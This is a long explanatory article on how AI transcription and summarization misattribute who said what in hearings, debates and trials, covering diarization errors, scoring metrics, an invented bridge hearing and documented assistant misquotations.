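# How Accurately AI Summaries Report Who Said What in Political and Legal Proceedings

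## What attribution faithfulness means in hearings, debates and trials

Attribution faithfulness is the degree to which a summary credits each statement to the person who made it and preserves its meaning and force. It matters most where people disagree on the record, as in committee hearings, parliamentary debates, depositions (sworn questioning before a trial) and trials. Legislatures, news sites and volunteers now use language models to summarize recordings and transcripts of these proceedings, and people who would not watch the full recordings read the summaries instead.

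A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes a summary by making these predictions repeatedly. Earlier summarizing programs were mostly extractive, meaning that they copied sentences from the source. An extractive summary can mislead by taking a sentence out of context, but it can't easily reverse a witness's answer. Language models usually write abstractive summaries, which put the content into new words. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) draws this distinction before testing five models on debates from the European Parliament. Abstractive summaries are easier to read, but the model has to write each attribution, such as "she said" or "he denied", anew instead of copying it from the transcript.

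Losing track of the speaker is a more serious error in a summary of a hearing or trial than in a summary of a lecture, because the participants want different outcomes and each person's role determines what their words count as. "The agency knew in March" is an accusation if a committee member says it, an admission if the agency's own witness says it, and a finding if a judge writes it in a ruling.

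Each role has its own way of speaking. Lawyers in cross-examination, and legislators who imitate them, ask leading questions, which contain the answer the questioner wants ("You never read the report, did you?"). Strictly speaking, the questioner has asserted nothing and may have no evidence, but the question is worded much like a statement of fact.

Much of what speakers say is also about what other people have said. On 13 October 2026 a House of Commons committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee then put their evidence straight to a second panel of current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. In such a session, the same accusation can appear first in a witness's testimony, then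 in a member's question, and again in a company's denial. Embedded speech here means words that a speaker reports from someone else, whether or not the speaker agrees with them.

A vague affiliation can also obscure who spoke. Before a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed Logan Graham as Anthropic's representative and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, among the whistleblowers. If a summary said "an Anthropic witness warned", readers could not tell whether the company's representative or the whistleblower had spoken.

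Reporters, opposing lawyers and the next committee all cite the record, usually from the official transcript, and a careful transcript marks what the transcriber did not know. COGE (2026), a New York City body that was collecting proposals for changes to the city charter, published a transcript of a hearing in Queens. Its labels include "THE CHAIR", "MULTIPLE SPEAKERS" and "UNIDENTIFIED SPEAKER 1", who seconded a motion to approve minutes. A faithful summary based only on that page can report that somebody seconded the motion, but it can't name the person.

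### An invented hearing

In an invented hearing, a legislative committee wants to know why a state agency took so long to close a cracked bridge. Member A asks the agency's witness, "Isn't it true your agency knew in March?" The witness answers that the agency learned of the crack in May. Member B then quotes an inspector who called the delay "indefensible", but says she disagrees with him.

A correct summary might run:

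> Member A suggested in a question that the agency had known about the crack in March. The witness said the agency learned of it in May. Member B quoted an inspector who called the delay "indefensible," then said she disagreed with the inspector.

This contains four attributed claims, an attributed claim being one unit of a summary that names a speaker and says what that speaker asserted, asked, argued, denied or decided. (Anyone who counts the inspector's remark separately gets five, and that sort of bookkeeping starts to matter once people try to put a number on accuracy.)

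A summary conveys the force of what people said through its verbs. "Asked whether" is acceptable for Member A's question but too weak, because "Isn't it true" signals what Member A believes or wants others to believe. "Alleged" is too strong, because Member A never committed to the claim. For the witness, "said" is neutral, "claimed" suggests that he is lying, and "admitted" would make his answer sound like a concession.

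The summary's faithfulness doesn't depend on when the agency really knew. If someone later finds an email in which an engineer reported the crack on 9 March, then the witness was mistaken or lied, but the summary is as faithful as it was before. A model that "fixed" his answer by changing May to March would misreport the testimony, even though the new date was correct. In adversarial settings, false statements are often the ones people most need reported exactly. A prosecutor weighing a perjury charge needs the answer the witness gave, and so does a lawyer who wants to confront him with it at trial.

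A summary that repeats a known falsehood without comment helps to spread it. The remedy is to leave the attributed claim unchanged and add a correction beside it, clearly marked as the summarizer's own. Checking facts and reporting speech are different tasks, and a summary can do one well while failing at the other.

Here are five ways to get the same hearing wrong.

| Error | Line in the faulty summary | What happened at the hearing |
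|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | "Member B said the agency learned of the crack in May." | The witness said it. |
| Stance reversal | "The witness confirmed that the agency knew in March." | He gave a date in May, which rules out March. |
| Question turned into a fact | "The agency had known about the crack since March." | Member A asked about March. Nobody asserted it. |
| Embedded speech credited to the person quoting it | "Member B called the delay 'indefensible'." | The inspector did. Member B quoted him and disagreed. |
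| Omission | "Member A suggested that the agency had known in March. Member B disagreed with an inspector who criticized the delay." | The witness answered Member A, and his answer is missing. |

Misattribution means crediting a statement to someone who did not make it. Stance reversal means naming the right speaker but reporting the opposite of their position.

Crediting embedded speech to the person quoting it is a kind of misattribution that is hard to catch. The word "indefensible" does occur in Member B's turn, so anyone who searches the transcript for it will find it under her name and may not check further. In this case the error also reverses her stance. If she had agreed with the inspector, the same summary line would have been right about her opinion and wrong only about whose word it was. The difference lies in three words, "I disagree with", which a summarizer might well drop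 to save space.

When a summary turns a question into a statement of fact, it omits the speaker. A reader who sees "the agency had known about the crack since March" can't tell whose words to check, and an audit that looks only at sentences with a named speaker will miss the error. I'd guess that a hostile witness would mind this error more than any other in the table, because it presents a disputed claim against him as fact when nobody has argued for it.

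Omission errors are harder to define because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Omitting the motion to approve the minutes, for example, does no harm. In the last row, though, the summary omits the only denial in the hearing, yet its attribution precision (the share of its attributed claims that are correct) is perfect because both sentences are accurate. Whether an omission counts as an error depends on how important the missing statement was, and the opposed parties will seldom agree on that. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, a Reboot Democracy essay about AI summaries of public input, proposes that the people whose words go into a summary should be able to contest it, which would at least give the witness a way to object to the omission.

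Bias is a pattern, so one missing answer does not prove it. Omission bias is a systematic difference between groups in how much of what they said the summary includes. Misrepresentation bias is a systematic difference in how often the summary credits them with things they did not say. Cunningham and colleagues use the older names, inclusion bias and hallucination bias. The groups might be early and late speakers, speakers of different languages, or political parties. If they are parties, any gap that remains after allowing for other causes is a partisan skew.

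### The same errors in published summaries

Hearing Hearings, a site with AI-written summaries and transcripts of 46 New York City Council hearings, warns readers that errors are possible and asks them to check the linked video. Its page *Insurance Accountability, Wage Theft and Emerging Consumer Scams* (2026) covers a committee hearing of 29 April 2026 at which Julie Menin, the Council's Speaker, argued for a new city office to monitor insurers. In the transcript, she says "we have also heard reports that" insurance for some buildings had surged by more than 300%. The summary's list of numbers gives this as "Some buildings have seen insurance surge over 300% from 2020 to 2023." The entry leaves out both Menin and the unnamed reports, so a claim she was passing on from others appears as fact.

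The same page also reports one claim both with and without its source. Menin told the committee that an earlier office she had created, for health care costs, had led to savings of over a billion dollars. The overview at the top correctly describes the office as one "which she credited with saving the city over a billion dollars", but in the list further down, the office "has saved the city over $1 billion". Menin was promoting a bill modelled on that office, so readers have good reason to want to know that the figure came from her. Anyone who copies that line from the list will not get her name with it.

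The transcript on that page gives times but no names, so a reader can tell that the 300% passage is Menin's only because the next person to speak thanks "Speaker". One of the figures in the transcript also seems wrong. Council Member Gale Brewer described a housing co-op whose insurance went from $93,000 to $33,000 a year later for the same policy, and said people from the co-op came to her office "very upset". A price drop would not explain why they were upset, and Brewer went on to complain that insurers were able to raise prices. She may have misspoken, or the transcription may have lost a digit. The summary repeats both figures as a sign of the market's volatility. It matches the transcript, but only the recording can show whether it matches what Brewer said.

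AI summaries can also get speakers' names wrong. Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), an AI-written news article about an Arizona House hearing on 5 March, credits the briefing to "Adam Cook Hook". The Arizona House of Representatives' *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) for that day lists him as Adam Kuckuk, of the National Conference of State Legislatures. A search for Kuckuk's name would miss the article even if it reported everything he said accurately.

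Official minutes also omit speakers, so language models are not responsible for every missing attribution. In the Kansas Legislature's *Minutes for HB2592* (2026), on a bill to set up an AI task force, "He stated that" introduces Representative Nick Hoheisel's first statement to the committee. The sentences after it have no attribution, including "Health care industry should be on the task force." Experienced readers of minutes know that the opening words apply to the whole paragraph. A program that extracts single sentences may lose that attribution and make one legislator's opinion look like the committee's.

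### Who summarizes proceedings with AI

Parliaments now commonly use AI, though the surveys don't show how many use it to summarize debates. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the Inter-Parliamentary Union's account of its May meeting in Rome, gives preliminary figures in which about 88% of parliaments reported some use of AI. Officials at the meeting said much of this use was informal and undeclared, with staff and members using personal accounts. COSAC (2026), the conference of EU parliaments' committees on European affairs, received 36 replies to a questionnaire early in the year. Eighteen of the parliaments and chambers use AI tools to draft or summarize documents, and 26 named accuracy or reliability as one of the main risks.

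Some institutions use AI to transcribe proceedings but not to summarize them. Albin (2026) reports that about 250 users in the German parliament had transcribed 2,344 hours of meetings as of 2025. A human supervisor checks the AI's live subtitles of plenary sittings in real time.

In 2024, a Texas House committee studying artificial intelligence used software to transcribe a five-and-a-half-hour hearing and gave the text to a language model, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*. The result was a 50-page report to the legislature, with a disclaimer on page two. A summary used this way is an official document that later readers will cite, rather than a convenience for people who missed the hearing.

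Civic groups have been more inventive, and some are more careful about sources. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) describe VoicesView, a tool they built for reading what residents told the city councils of Ann Arbor and Seattle. Software transcribes recordings of 110 meetings and performs diarization, the automatic division of a recording by speaker. When a user types in an issue, the tool finds ten relevant comments and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview summarizes them. Each statement in the summary links to the full text of the comment behind it and to the video at the right moment. The tool anonymizes commenters to protect them, so it attributes statements through these links, where a summary of a parliamentary debate would use names. It also leaves out everything the council members said, which limits the summary to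 one kind of speaker but means readers don't see any replies.

BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* provides source text for summaries. The civic technology group has published a transcript of the Council's AI hearing of 5 October 2026, with a table of every speaker's turns and their times. The hearing lasted just over ten hours, with 106 speakers and 830 turns. The group tells users to check the video before quoting anyone, and discloses on the same page that its own executive director testified at the hearing.

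*Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in September 2026. The guidelines allow judges to use generative AI for certain supporting tasks, but not in place of judicial reasoning, deliberation or the assessment of evidence. Summarizing testimony is close to a prohibited use, because whoever decides that a witness "conceded" a point has already begun to assess the evidence.

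## Speaker errors in the transcript

Language models usually summarize a hearing from its transcript. If the transcript attributes a witness's answer to the member who questioned him, a summary that follows it closely will repeat the mistake. Making a transcript takes up to five steps, and a speaker's identity can be lost at any of them.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
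| Recording | Voices in the room or on a video link | An audio file, often with everyone on one channel | Noise, distant microphones, gaps |
| Speech recognition | The audio file | Words with times | Misheard, missing or invented words |
| Diarization | The same audio file | Stretches of time with labels such as "Speaker 3" | Two people under one label, or one person under two |
| Name matching | The labelled transcript, sometimes with voice samples | Names in place of labels | A real participant's name on someone else's words |
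| Human editing | The draft and usually the recording | The published record | Slips, and deliberate changes of wording |

### From voices to names

Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used pyannote, an open-source diarization program, on recordings of US city council meetings. The program finds stretches of speech, describes the voice in each as a list of numbers, and gives stretches with similar numbers the same label. To check the labels, three research assistants listened to pairs of clips from four cities. In 12.2% of the pairs with the same label, most of the assistants heard two different people. In 7.3% of the pairs with different labels, most heard the same person. Both kinds of error tended to occur where people talked over each other.

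Crosstalk also made every system in a larger comparison mislabel speakers more often. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven transcription systems on 33 hours of meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and other conversation, mostly in Chinese and English. When other voices covered at least half of an utterance, the rate of wrong speaker labels was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than for utterances in the same recordings with no crosstalk. The systems detected 71–93% of the overlapping speech but attributed only 31–63% of it to the right person.

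Quick exchanges lead to more mislabeled speakers even when people wait their turn. Within half a second of a change of speaker, wrong labels rose by 1.5 to 4.2 points, while word errors didn't clearly change. Cross-examination has many of these quick changes. The systems also confused people with similar voices more often, again without crosstalk. Poor sound mostly led to misheard words and had little effect on speaker labels. Wrong words may therefore be the bigger risk for a witness on a bad video link. However, He and colleagues did not test video links separately, and lag also makes people talk over each other.

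The speaker labels must still be matched to names. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to identify each speaker from the text of California council meeting transcripts, which is often possible because members of the public usually introduce themselves. The model and a research assistant both named 960 speakers, and their last names matched exactly in 74% of cases. In 125 cases the two names were completely different, and in 86% of those the model's choice appeared elsewhere in the same transcript. The model had usually put a real participant's name on the wrong segment, which is harder for a reader to notice than an invented name. The assistants also worked from the text alone, so the model and an assistant could agree on the wrong person if the transcript was bad.

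A human transcriber can write "UNIDENTIFIED SPEAKER", as in the transcripts of New York City's charter hearings, but automatic diarization either assigns the voice to some speaker label or omits it. Liu and colleagues discarded every segment shorter than half a second because most were coughs, microphone noise or brief crosstalk.

Speaker errors can occur even with a professional transcript that prints speakers' names, because software still has to split it into turns. For *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of US congressional hearings, researchers checked 5,000 turns that their program had extracted and found 302 wrong. In 226 of these, the program had joined separate turns, which can leave one person's words under another's name.

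### Counting the errors

The diarization error rate (DER) measures time. Human listeners mark who was speaking when, and the scorer adds up the seconds of speech that the system missed, the seconds it marked as speech when nobody was talking, and the seconds it gave to the wrong speaker:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + wrong speaker) / total speech time

The ordinary word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It does not account for who spoke them. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions that do. The best known is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER). It joins all the words under each speaker label, compares them with all the words each person said, and uses the pairing of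 labels and people that gives the fewest errors. A word under the wrong label normally counts twice, as an extra word for one speaker and a missing word for the other.

In the invented bridge hearing, Member A asks, "Isn't it true your agency knew in March?" (8 words), and the witness replies, "No. We learned of it in May" (7 words). The system gets all 15 words right but attaches "No" to the end of Member A's turn. The WER is zero. Member A has one word too many and the witness has one too few, so the cpWER is (1 + 1)/15, or 13.3%. If the system had put the whole answer under Member A's label, the cpWER would be (7 + 7)/15, or 93.3%, and the WER would still be zero.

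If the exchange contains 5.5 seconds of speech and "No" takes half a second, the DER is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. In practice the score might be zero, because scorers often ignore a short margin, called a collar, around each change of speaker to allow for uncertainty about when a turn begins. A collar of half a second on either side would cover the whole of "No". Leaving out such a short answer hardly matters for most meetings, but in testimony the most important answer may be a single word.

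Since cpWER uses the most favourable pairing, an otherwise correct transcript that swaps the names of Member A and the witness from beginning to end gets a perfect score. The names have to be checked separately.

*SoulX-Transcriber* (2026), a technical report on a transcription model, uses the difference between cpWER and WER to measure speaker errors. That works for the misplaced "No", but crosstalk can distort it. The best system in MS-Bench had a cpWER of 21.95% and a WER of 22.49%, which would make its speaker errors less than zero. This is probably because simultaneous sentences have no single correct order, and ordinary WER penalizes a transcript that orders them differently from the reference.

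### Error rates in 2026

Commercial services still make many errors on ordinary meetings. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested five of them on 129 office meetings, each recorded by a single device away from the speakers' mouths. The services were ElevenLabs Scribe v2, PyannoteAI Precision-2, AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro, Deepgram Nova-3 and OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize. The researchers did the work at Foyer and were comparing the services with their own system. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (Menon, Nethil and Manohar, 2026) used recordings of court hearings from the Supreme Court of India.

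| Test | Recordings | Systems | DER | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | 7 US local government meetings | pyannote 3.1 | 0.4–21.7% | Not reported |
| He and colleagues (MS-Bench), October 2026 | 33 hours of mixed conversation | Seven systems | 11–40% | 22–55% |
| Vispute and colleagues, September 2026 | 129 office meetings | Five commercial services | 25–44% | 34–55% |
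| Menon and colleagues, October 2026 | 4 Indian Supreme Court hearings | Streaming Sortformer, limited to four speakers | 51.9% | 82.7% |
| Menon and colleagues, October 2026 | The same hearings | The same, after re-linking voices | 24.9% | 24.4% |

The DER figures in the table can't be compared directly because the tests used different collars. The low figures for local government also somewhat understate the error, because the annotators started from pyannote's own output and corrected it. When Liu and colleagues scored the annotators against each other, the DER was 15.2%. Two of the seven meetings, both from Brockton, Massachusetts, had by far the highest error rates. Most of the Brockton recordings are of school committees and subcommittees, with noisier sound and more crosstalk than a formal council session.

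Deepgram's Nova-3 had the highest cpWER of the five commercial services. The maker of citymeetings.nyc, which summarizes New York City Council meetings, also uses Deepgram for transcription and diarization, and acknowledges errors in the transcripts. A council chamber where people speak into microphones should be easier to transcribe than those offices, so the 55% probably doesn't apply there.

The court result arose because Streaming Sortformer, an Nvidia program that labels speakers in live audio, has four slots for speakers, and the hearings had between 5 and 23 speakers. When a slot falls free, the program gives it to whoever talks next, so several people end up under one label. Across 1,418 recordings of various kinds, having more than four speakers barely changed how much speech the program missed, but the share of speech time assigned to the wrong speaker rose from 4% to 25%. A lawyer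 reading such a transcript would see fluent text with no sign that one label covered several people.

Menon and colleagues added a second program that stores a voiceprint for each person and changes the labels when a known voice returns. It recovered 20 of the 23 speakers in the largest hearing. Perfect speaker boundaries would have lowered the cpWER to 15.9%, so the program had removed most of the avoidable error. In the hearing with only five speakers, however, the DER worsened from 25.3% to 30.0%. The number of speakers a transcription system can follow is therefore important when choosing one for hearings.

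### French debates with the speakers removed

In *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) tested how a bad transcript affects the summary. They work at Aday, a Paris company that needs summaries of political debates from models small enough to run on its own computers. They took a public collection of French debates with human-written summaries and damaged the transcripts to resemble the company's own. First they removed the speaker's name from the start of each turn, ran the turns together and stripped out capitals and punctuation. Then they replaced some words with similar-sounding ones or a marker for an unknown word, and inserted interjections such as "euh". Finally they cut the text into pieces and rejoined them with some passages interleaved.

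When the prompt was a simple request for a summary, the noise lowered the ROUGE-1 scores of the two better models by about a third or more. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 44.4 to 29.5, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 33.2 to 19.4. Flan-T5 large and Llama-3.2-3B did so badly on clean text that the noise made little difference to their scores.

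The researchers then counted the debates in which a summary named every speaker. A DeepSeek model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on debates and their summaries named every speaker in 48.3% of debates. Mistral, prompted to work step by step, named every speaker in 17.2% of debates and only one participant in about as many. Invented names were also far more common in Mistral's summaries.

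This is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it looks. The systems compared used different models as well as different methods, and Mistral's step-by-step prompt contained instructions to find the main ideas, select passages and rewrite them, but no mention of speakers. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the fine-tuning used clean or noisy transcripts. The percentages would fit 14 and 5 debates out of 29, so the test was probably small. A summary that named both candidates would also have passed even if it swapped all their arguments.

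The two systems identified speakers about equally well in five real debates from the company. The fine-tuned model sometimes attributed quotes to people who appeared in its fine-tuning data, which is a serious error in a political summary.

### Correcting labels during a meeting

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a system that lets meeting participants, who know who spoke, correct speaker labels during the meeting. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. During the meeting, a language model shows a short running summary of who said what, and a participant who spots a mistake can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." The model finds the passage and reassigns it to Rosa. If the audio of that passage is long enough, the system also saves it as a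 new sample of her voice.

On 16 recorded meetings, the diarization error rate (DER) fell from 36.32% to 24.70%, and the share of speech time attributed to the wrong speaker fell from 22.05% to 10.43%. The corrections themselves contributed little. Automatically splitting segments that contained several voices had already lowered the DER to 31.60%, and adding corrections without the new voice samples left it at 31.94%. Most of the further gain came from the samples, which prevented later mistakes.

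GPT-4o made all of these corrections, simulating the participants with access to the true transcript. In a check on other meetings, only 78.9% of its corrections were right. When three of the researchers tried a simpler prototype, they made 13 corrections, of which the software detected 9, and a typical correction took 18.5 seconds. A committee chair is unlikely to allow such interruptions during testimony, but a clerk could type corrections without interrupting anyone.

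### The recording and the official record

Even a perfect transcript of the recording may differ from the official record. Hansard, the report of debates in the UK Parliament, is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed (UK Parliament, *About Hansard (the Official Report)*). Sometimes whole remarks are removed too. In January 2008, the Speaker of the Commons announced that two "sedentary remarks", meaning comments from members who were sitting down, would be removed from the permanent record (Feldman 2025, *Unfit for Hansard?*). The rules can also differ within one parliament. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors should make speeches in the chambers readable but largely keep the exact words of committee witnesses.

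Members have long had some say in the text. In an early twentieth-century exchange in Hansard's *Official Report*, the Speaker explained that the editor rejected changes to the general sense of a speech but accepted corrections of grammar, redundancies and incorrect dates. A corrected date could matter in the bridge hearing, where the whole dispute is about a date.

Hansard has also named the wrong speaker. In June 1967, a member complained that the day's report had left out one of his sentences and credited the rest of his speech to another member, who had only intervened. The Speaker apologized and promised a correction in the bound volume (Hansard, 1967). Ministers also make roughly 100 factual corrections a year after inadvertently misleading the House, according to UK Parliament's *Correcting the record*. A summary written on the day can therefore report a minister's words accurately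 but lack the corrected answer.

In the United States, members of Congress can correct their remarks for the Congressional Record and, with permission to "revise and extend" them, add text they never spoke. The House prints undelivered remarks in a different typeface, but this formatting is lost when someone pastes the page into a language model as plain text. In federal civil cases, if a deposition witness or a party has asked for a review, the witness gets 30 days to list changes "in form or substance" and give reasons. This list, called an errata sheet, goes with the transcript, and courts disagree about how far it can alter an answer.

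An auditor has to choose a standard before counting errors. To find the summarizer's own mistakes, the auditor should compare the summary with the exact transcript the summarizer received. To check whether the summary reports what people said in the room, the auditor should use the recording. A summary that claims to describe the official record should match that record, including later corrections. Auditors can't safely rely on software to match the record to the audio. Menon and colleagues had court transcripts with speakers' names and automatically aligned times, and when they checked these against the audio by hand, the diarization error rate (DER) was 41.1%.

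## How a summary changes who said what

A language model can credit words to the wrong person even when a clerk has checked every word and name in the transcript against the recording. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways summarizing changes the text that make this possible. The model gathers information scattered over many turns into a few sentences. It also turns first- and second-person speech ("I told you") into a third-person report ("the witness said he had told the committee").

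A transcript names the speaker once, at the start of a turn, and the meaning of words like "I" and "you" depends on that name. "I" means the witness in one turn and the chair in the next. "You" may mean the witness or the agency he works for, and the transcript seldom specifies which. If a member says "you knew in March", a summary has to report either that the witness knew or that the agency did. If the member meant the agency, a summary that names the witness wrongly reports a personal accusation against him.

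Here are seven ways a summary can change who said what, with example lines from a second day of the invented bridge hearing, when the committee calls more witnesses.

| Error | In the transcript | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers merged | Contractor: "They should have closed the bridge in April." Union representative: "They should have closed it to trucks." | The contractor and the union representative said the agency should have closed the bridge in April. |
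| Pronoun misread | Witness: "Ms. Lund wrote to Ms. Okafor about the broken sensor. She never replied." | The witness said Lund never replied about the sensor. |
| Outer speaker lost | Witness: "My deputy told me the inspector had signed off." | The deputy said the inspector had signed off. |
| Allegation becomes a fact | Member B: "I'm alleging that the contractor falsified the weld records." | The committee discussed the contractor's falsified weld records. |
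| Hedge dropped | Engineer: "The crack may have been there since winter. I can't be sure." | The engineer said the crack had been there since winter. |
| Question becomes an assertion | Member A: "Did anyone warn the governor's office?" | Member A said the agency had warned the governor's office. |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | Witness: "We could have moved faster on this one." | The witness said the agency was "too slow". |

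Ramnath and colleagues counted several of these errors in summaries of chats. Journalists counted others in AI answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Neither study varied one feature of the source at a time to find what causes the errors, so the explanations are mostly conjecture.

### Merged speakers and misread pronouns

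A one-page summary of a hearing with 106 speakers, such as the New York City Council's hearing on AI, has no room for a sentence on each speaker, so it has to group them. But "both witnesses said" is accurate only if both of them said it. The merged sentence in the table uses the contractor's date and omits the union representative's limit to trucks, so it attributes to her a position she never took.

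Merging speakers' positions does more damage when the speakers are opponents. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors from the same study, includes Perplexity's answer to the question "Why can't Ukraine join NATO?" The answer included the claims that Ukraine can't join during a war and that its possible membership was a reason for the invasion, but didn't make clear that they came from opposing sides. A reader could take them for one agreed account.

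A summary that uses a collective noun such as "critics" can also attribute a view to people who never expressed it. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had not criticized him, and its evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling". In a summary of a hearing, "Opponents of the bill, including..." carries the same risk, especially for a witness who gave technical evidence and took no side.

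Readers need some knowledge of the world to work out who a pronoun refers to. The grammar of the Lund and Okafor example doesn't settle who "she" is, but readers can tell because they know that the person who receives a letter is the one who can fail to answer it. Ramnath and colleagues count swapped and wrongly identified speakers together, so their data can't be used to tell how many of the mistakes began with a pronoun.

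The model may also have to choose a pronoun for a speaker whose gender the transcript doesn't reveal. Ramnath and colleagues use the term "speaker identity bias" for an unsupported guess of this kind. They found none in their own data, where the only speakers were "Human" and "Assistant", but saw it in a preliminary look at another collection of dialogues.

A summary can misattribute a quote even when the source clearly identifies the speaker. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. One plausible cause is that Zelensky's name appears far more often in text about Ukraine, which makes the model more likely to generate it. If so, summaries would tend to credit party leaders and committee chairs with remarks made by less famous colleagues.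 Swapping the names in a transcript and summarizing it again would be a simple way to test this.

### Speech inside speech

In *Out of the Mouths of MPs*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2024) annotated more than 7,700 events of speech, thought and writing in German parliamentary debates. For each event, they marked the word that signals it, such as "said" or "promised", and its roles, including the source (whose words or thoughts they are), the addressee and the message.

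One event can sit inside the message of another. Suppose an MP says, "Last week the minister told this House that the inspectors had assured her the bridge was safe." Using those roles, the sentence comes apart like this:

| Signalled by | Source | Addressee | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name at the start of the turn | The MP | The chamber | The minister told the House about the inspectors' assurance |
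| "told" | The minister | The House | The inspectors had assured her that the bridge was safe |
| "assured" | The inspectors | The minister ("her") | The bridge was safe |

A perfect transcript labels only the top row, and the model has to infer the rest. It then has to shorten the result, and every obvious way to do that changes who is vouching for the bridge. "The MP said the bridge was safe" is wrong. "The minister said the bridge was safe" commits her to a claim she had passed on from others. No inspector spoke in the debate, so "The inspectors said the bridge was safe" rests only on an MP's account of a minister's account of a conversation. If the inspectors later deny it, the summary will have misquoted them. A safer short version is "The MP said the minister had cited assurances from inspectors."

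The German corpus shows what a summary has to keep track of, but it doesn't measure how often summarizers get it wrong. News articles offer a partial parallel, because a journalist reports the words of others much as a member does in a debate. In the EBU study, assistants repeatedly attributed a person's opinion to the outlet that reported it. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the German broadcaster's news service, when it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini credited VRT NWS in Belgium with financial economist Tom Simonts's view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. The same error in a summary of a court ruling would attribute a litigant's argument to the court when the judge had restated it only to reject it.

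The wording of the test questions may have contributed to this error. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Similarly, asking for a summary of "what Member B said" might make a model more likely to attribute anything in her turn to her, including words she quotes in order to reject them. This is a guess, but comparing summaries requested with and without her name could test it.

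### Allegations, hedges and questions

"She alleged that the contractor falsified the records" is still grammatical without its first three words. Hedges such as "may have" and "as far as I recall" are just as easy to remove. A model writing to a length limit can cut these words and keep the topic, names and numbers, which probably helps explain why attributions and hedges disappear. The EBU's study did not test this directly. Copilot gave the shortest answers and most often left out necessary context, but it was no worse than the other assistants at separating opinion from fact.

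In two of its errors, Copilot presented an interested party's claim as fact. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation without attributing it, although several economists had refuted it. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". It took this claim from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, but did not attribute it to him. An interview is close to testimony, since one person asks questions and another answers them.

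People often begin a conversation by explaining why they want to know something, and Ramnath and colleagues noticed that the summaries tended to open by presenting that explanation as true. They saw this in several cases but didn't test whether moving the explanation elsewhere in the conversation made a difference. Committee members often preface a question with their own version of events, so the openings of exchanges are worth checking closely in summaries of hearings too.

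A summary can show that a speaker was uncertain but leave out how uncertain. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the toll "could exceed 10,000". If an expert witness told a committee that an outcome had "about one chance in three", a summary saying only that it "could" happen would lose the same information.

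Omitting a limit on a claim can do as much harm as omitting a hedge. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough data to study only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT's two numbers were correct, but leaving out how few events were studied gave an impression close to the opposite of the finding.

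A summary can also turn a question into an assertion. If Member A asks whether the agency had warned the governor's office, and the summary reports that she said it had, the summary attributes to her a factual claim that opponents can hold against her. Ramnath and colleagues count such changes under "changed meaning", a broader category that also includes exaggeration and misread idioms, so they give no separate rate for questions.

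A model can even report a source's silence on a subject as a statement about it. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on 1tv.ge, the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". A hearing summary would make the same error if it included "the witness denied warning the governor's office" when nobody had asked the witness about it.

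### Quotation marks around a paraphrase

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. A language model ordinarily generates those words the same way it generates the rest of its text, with no separate step for copying from the source. Its training text includes many accurate quotations, and it often reproduces the source, but unless the developer adds a check, nothing prevents it from putting a paraphrase inside the quotation marks. This explains how misquotations can happen, though it is harder to say why a particular quotation goes wrong.

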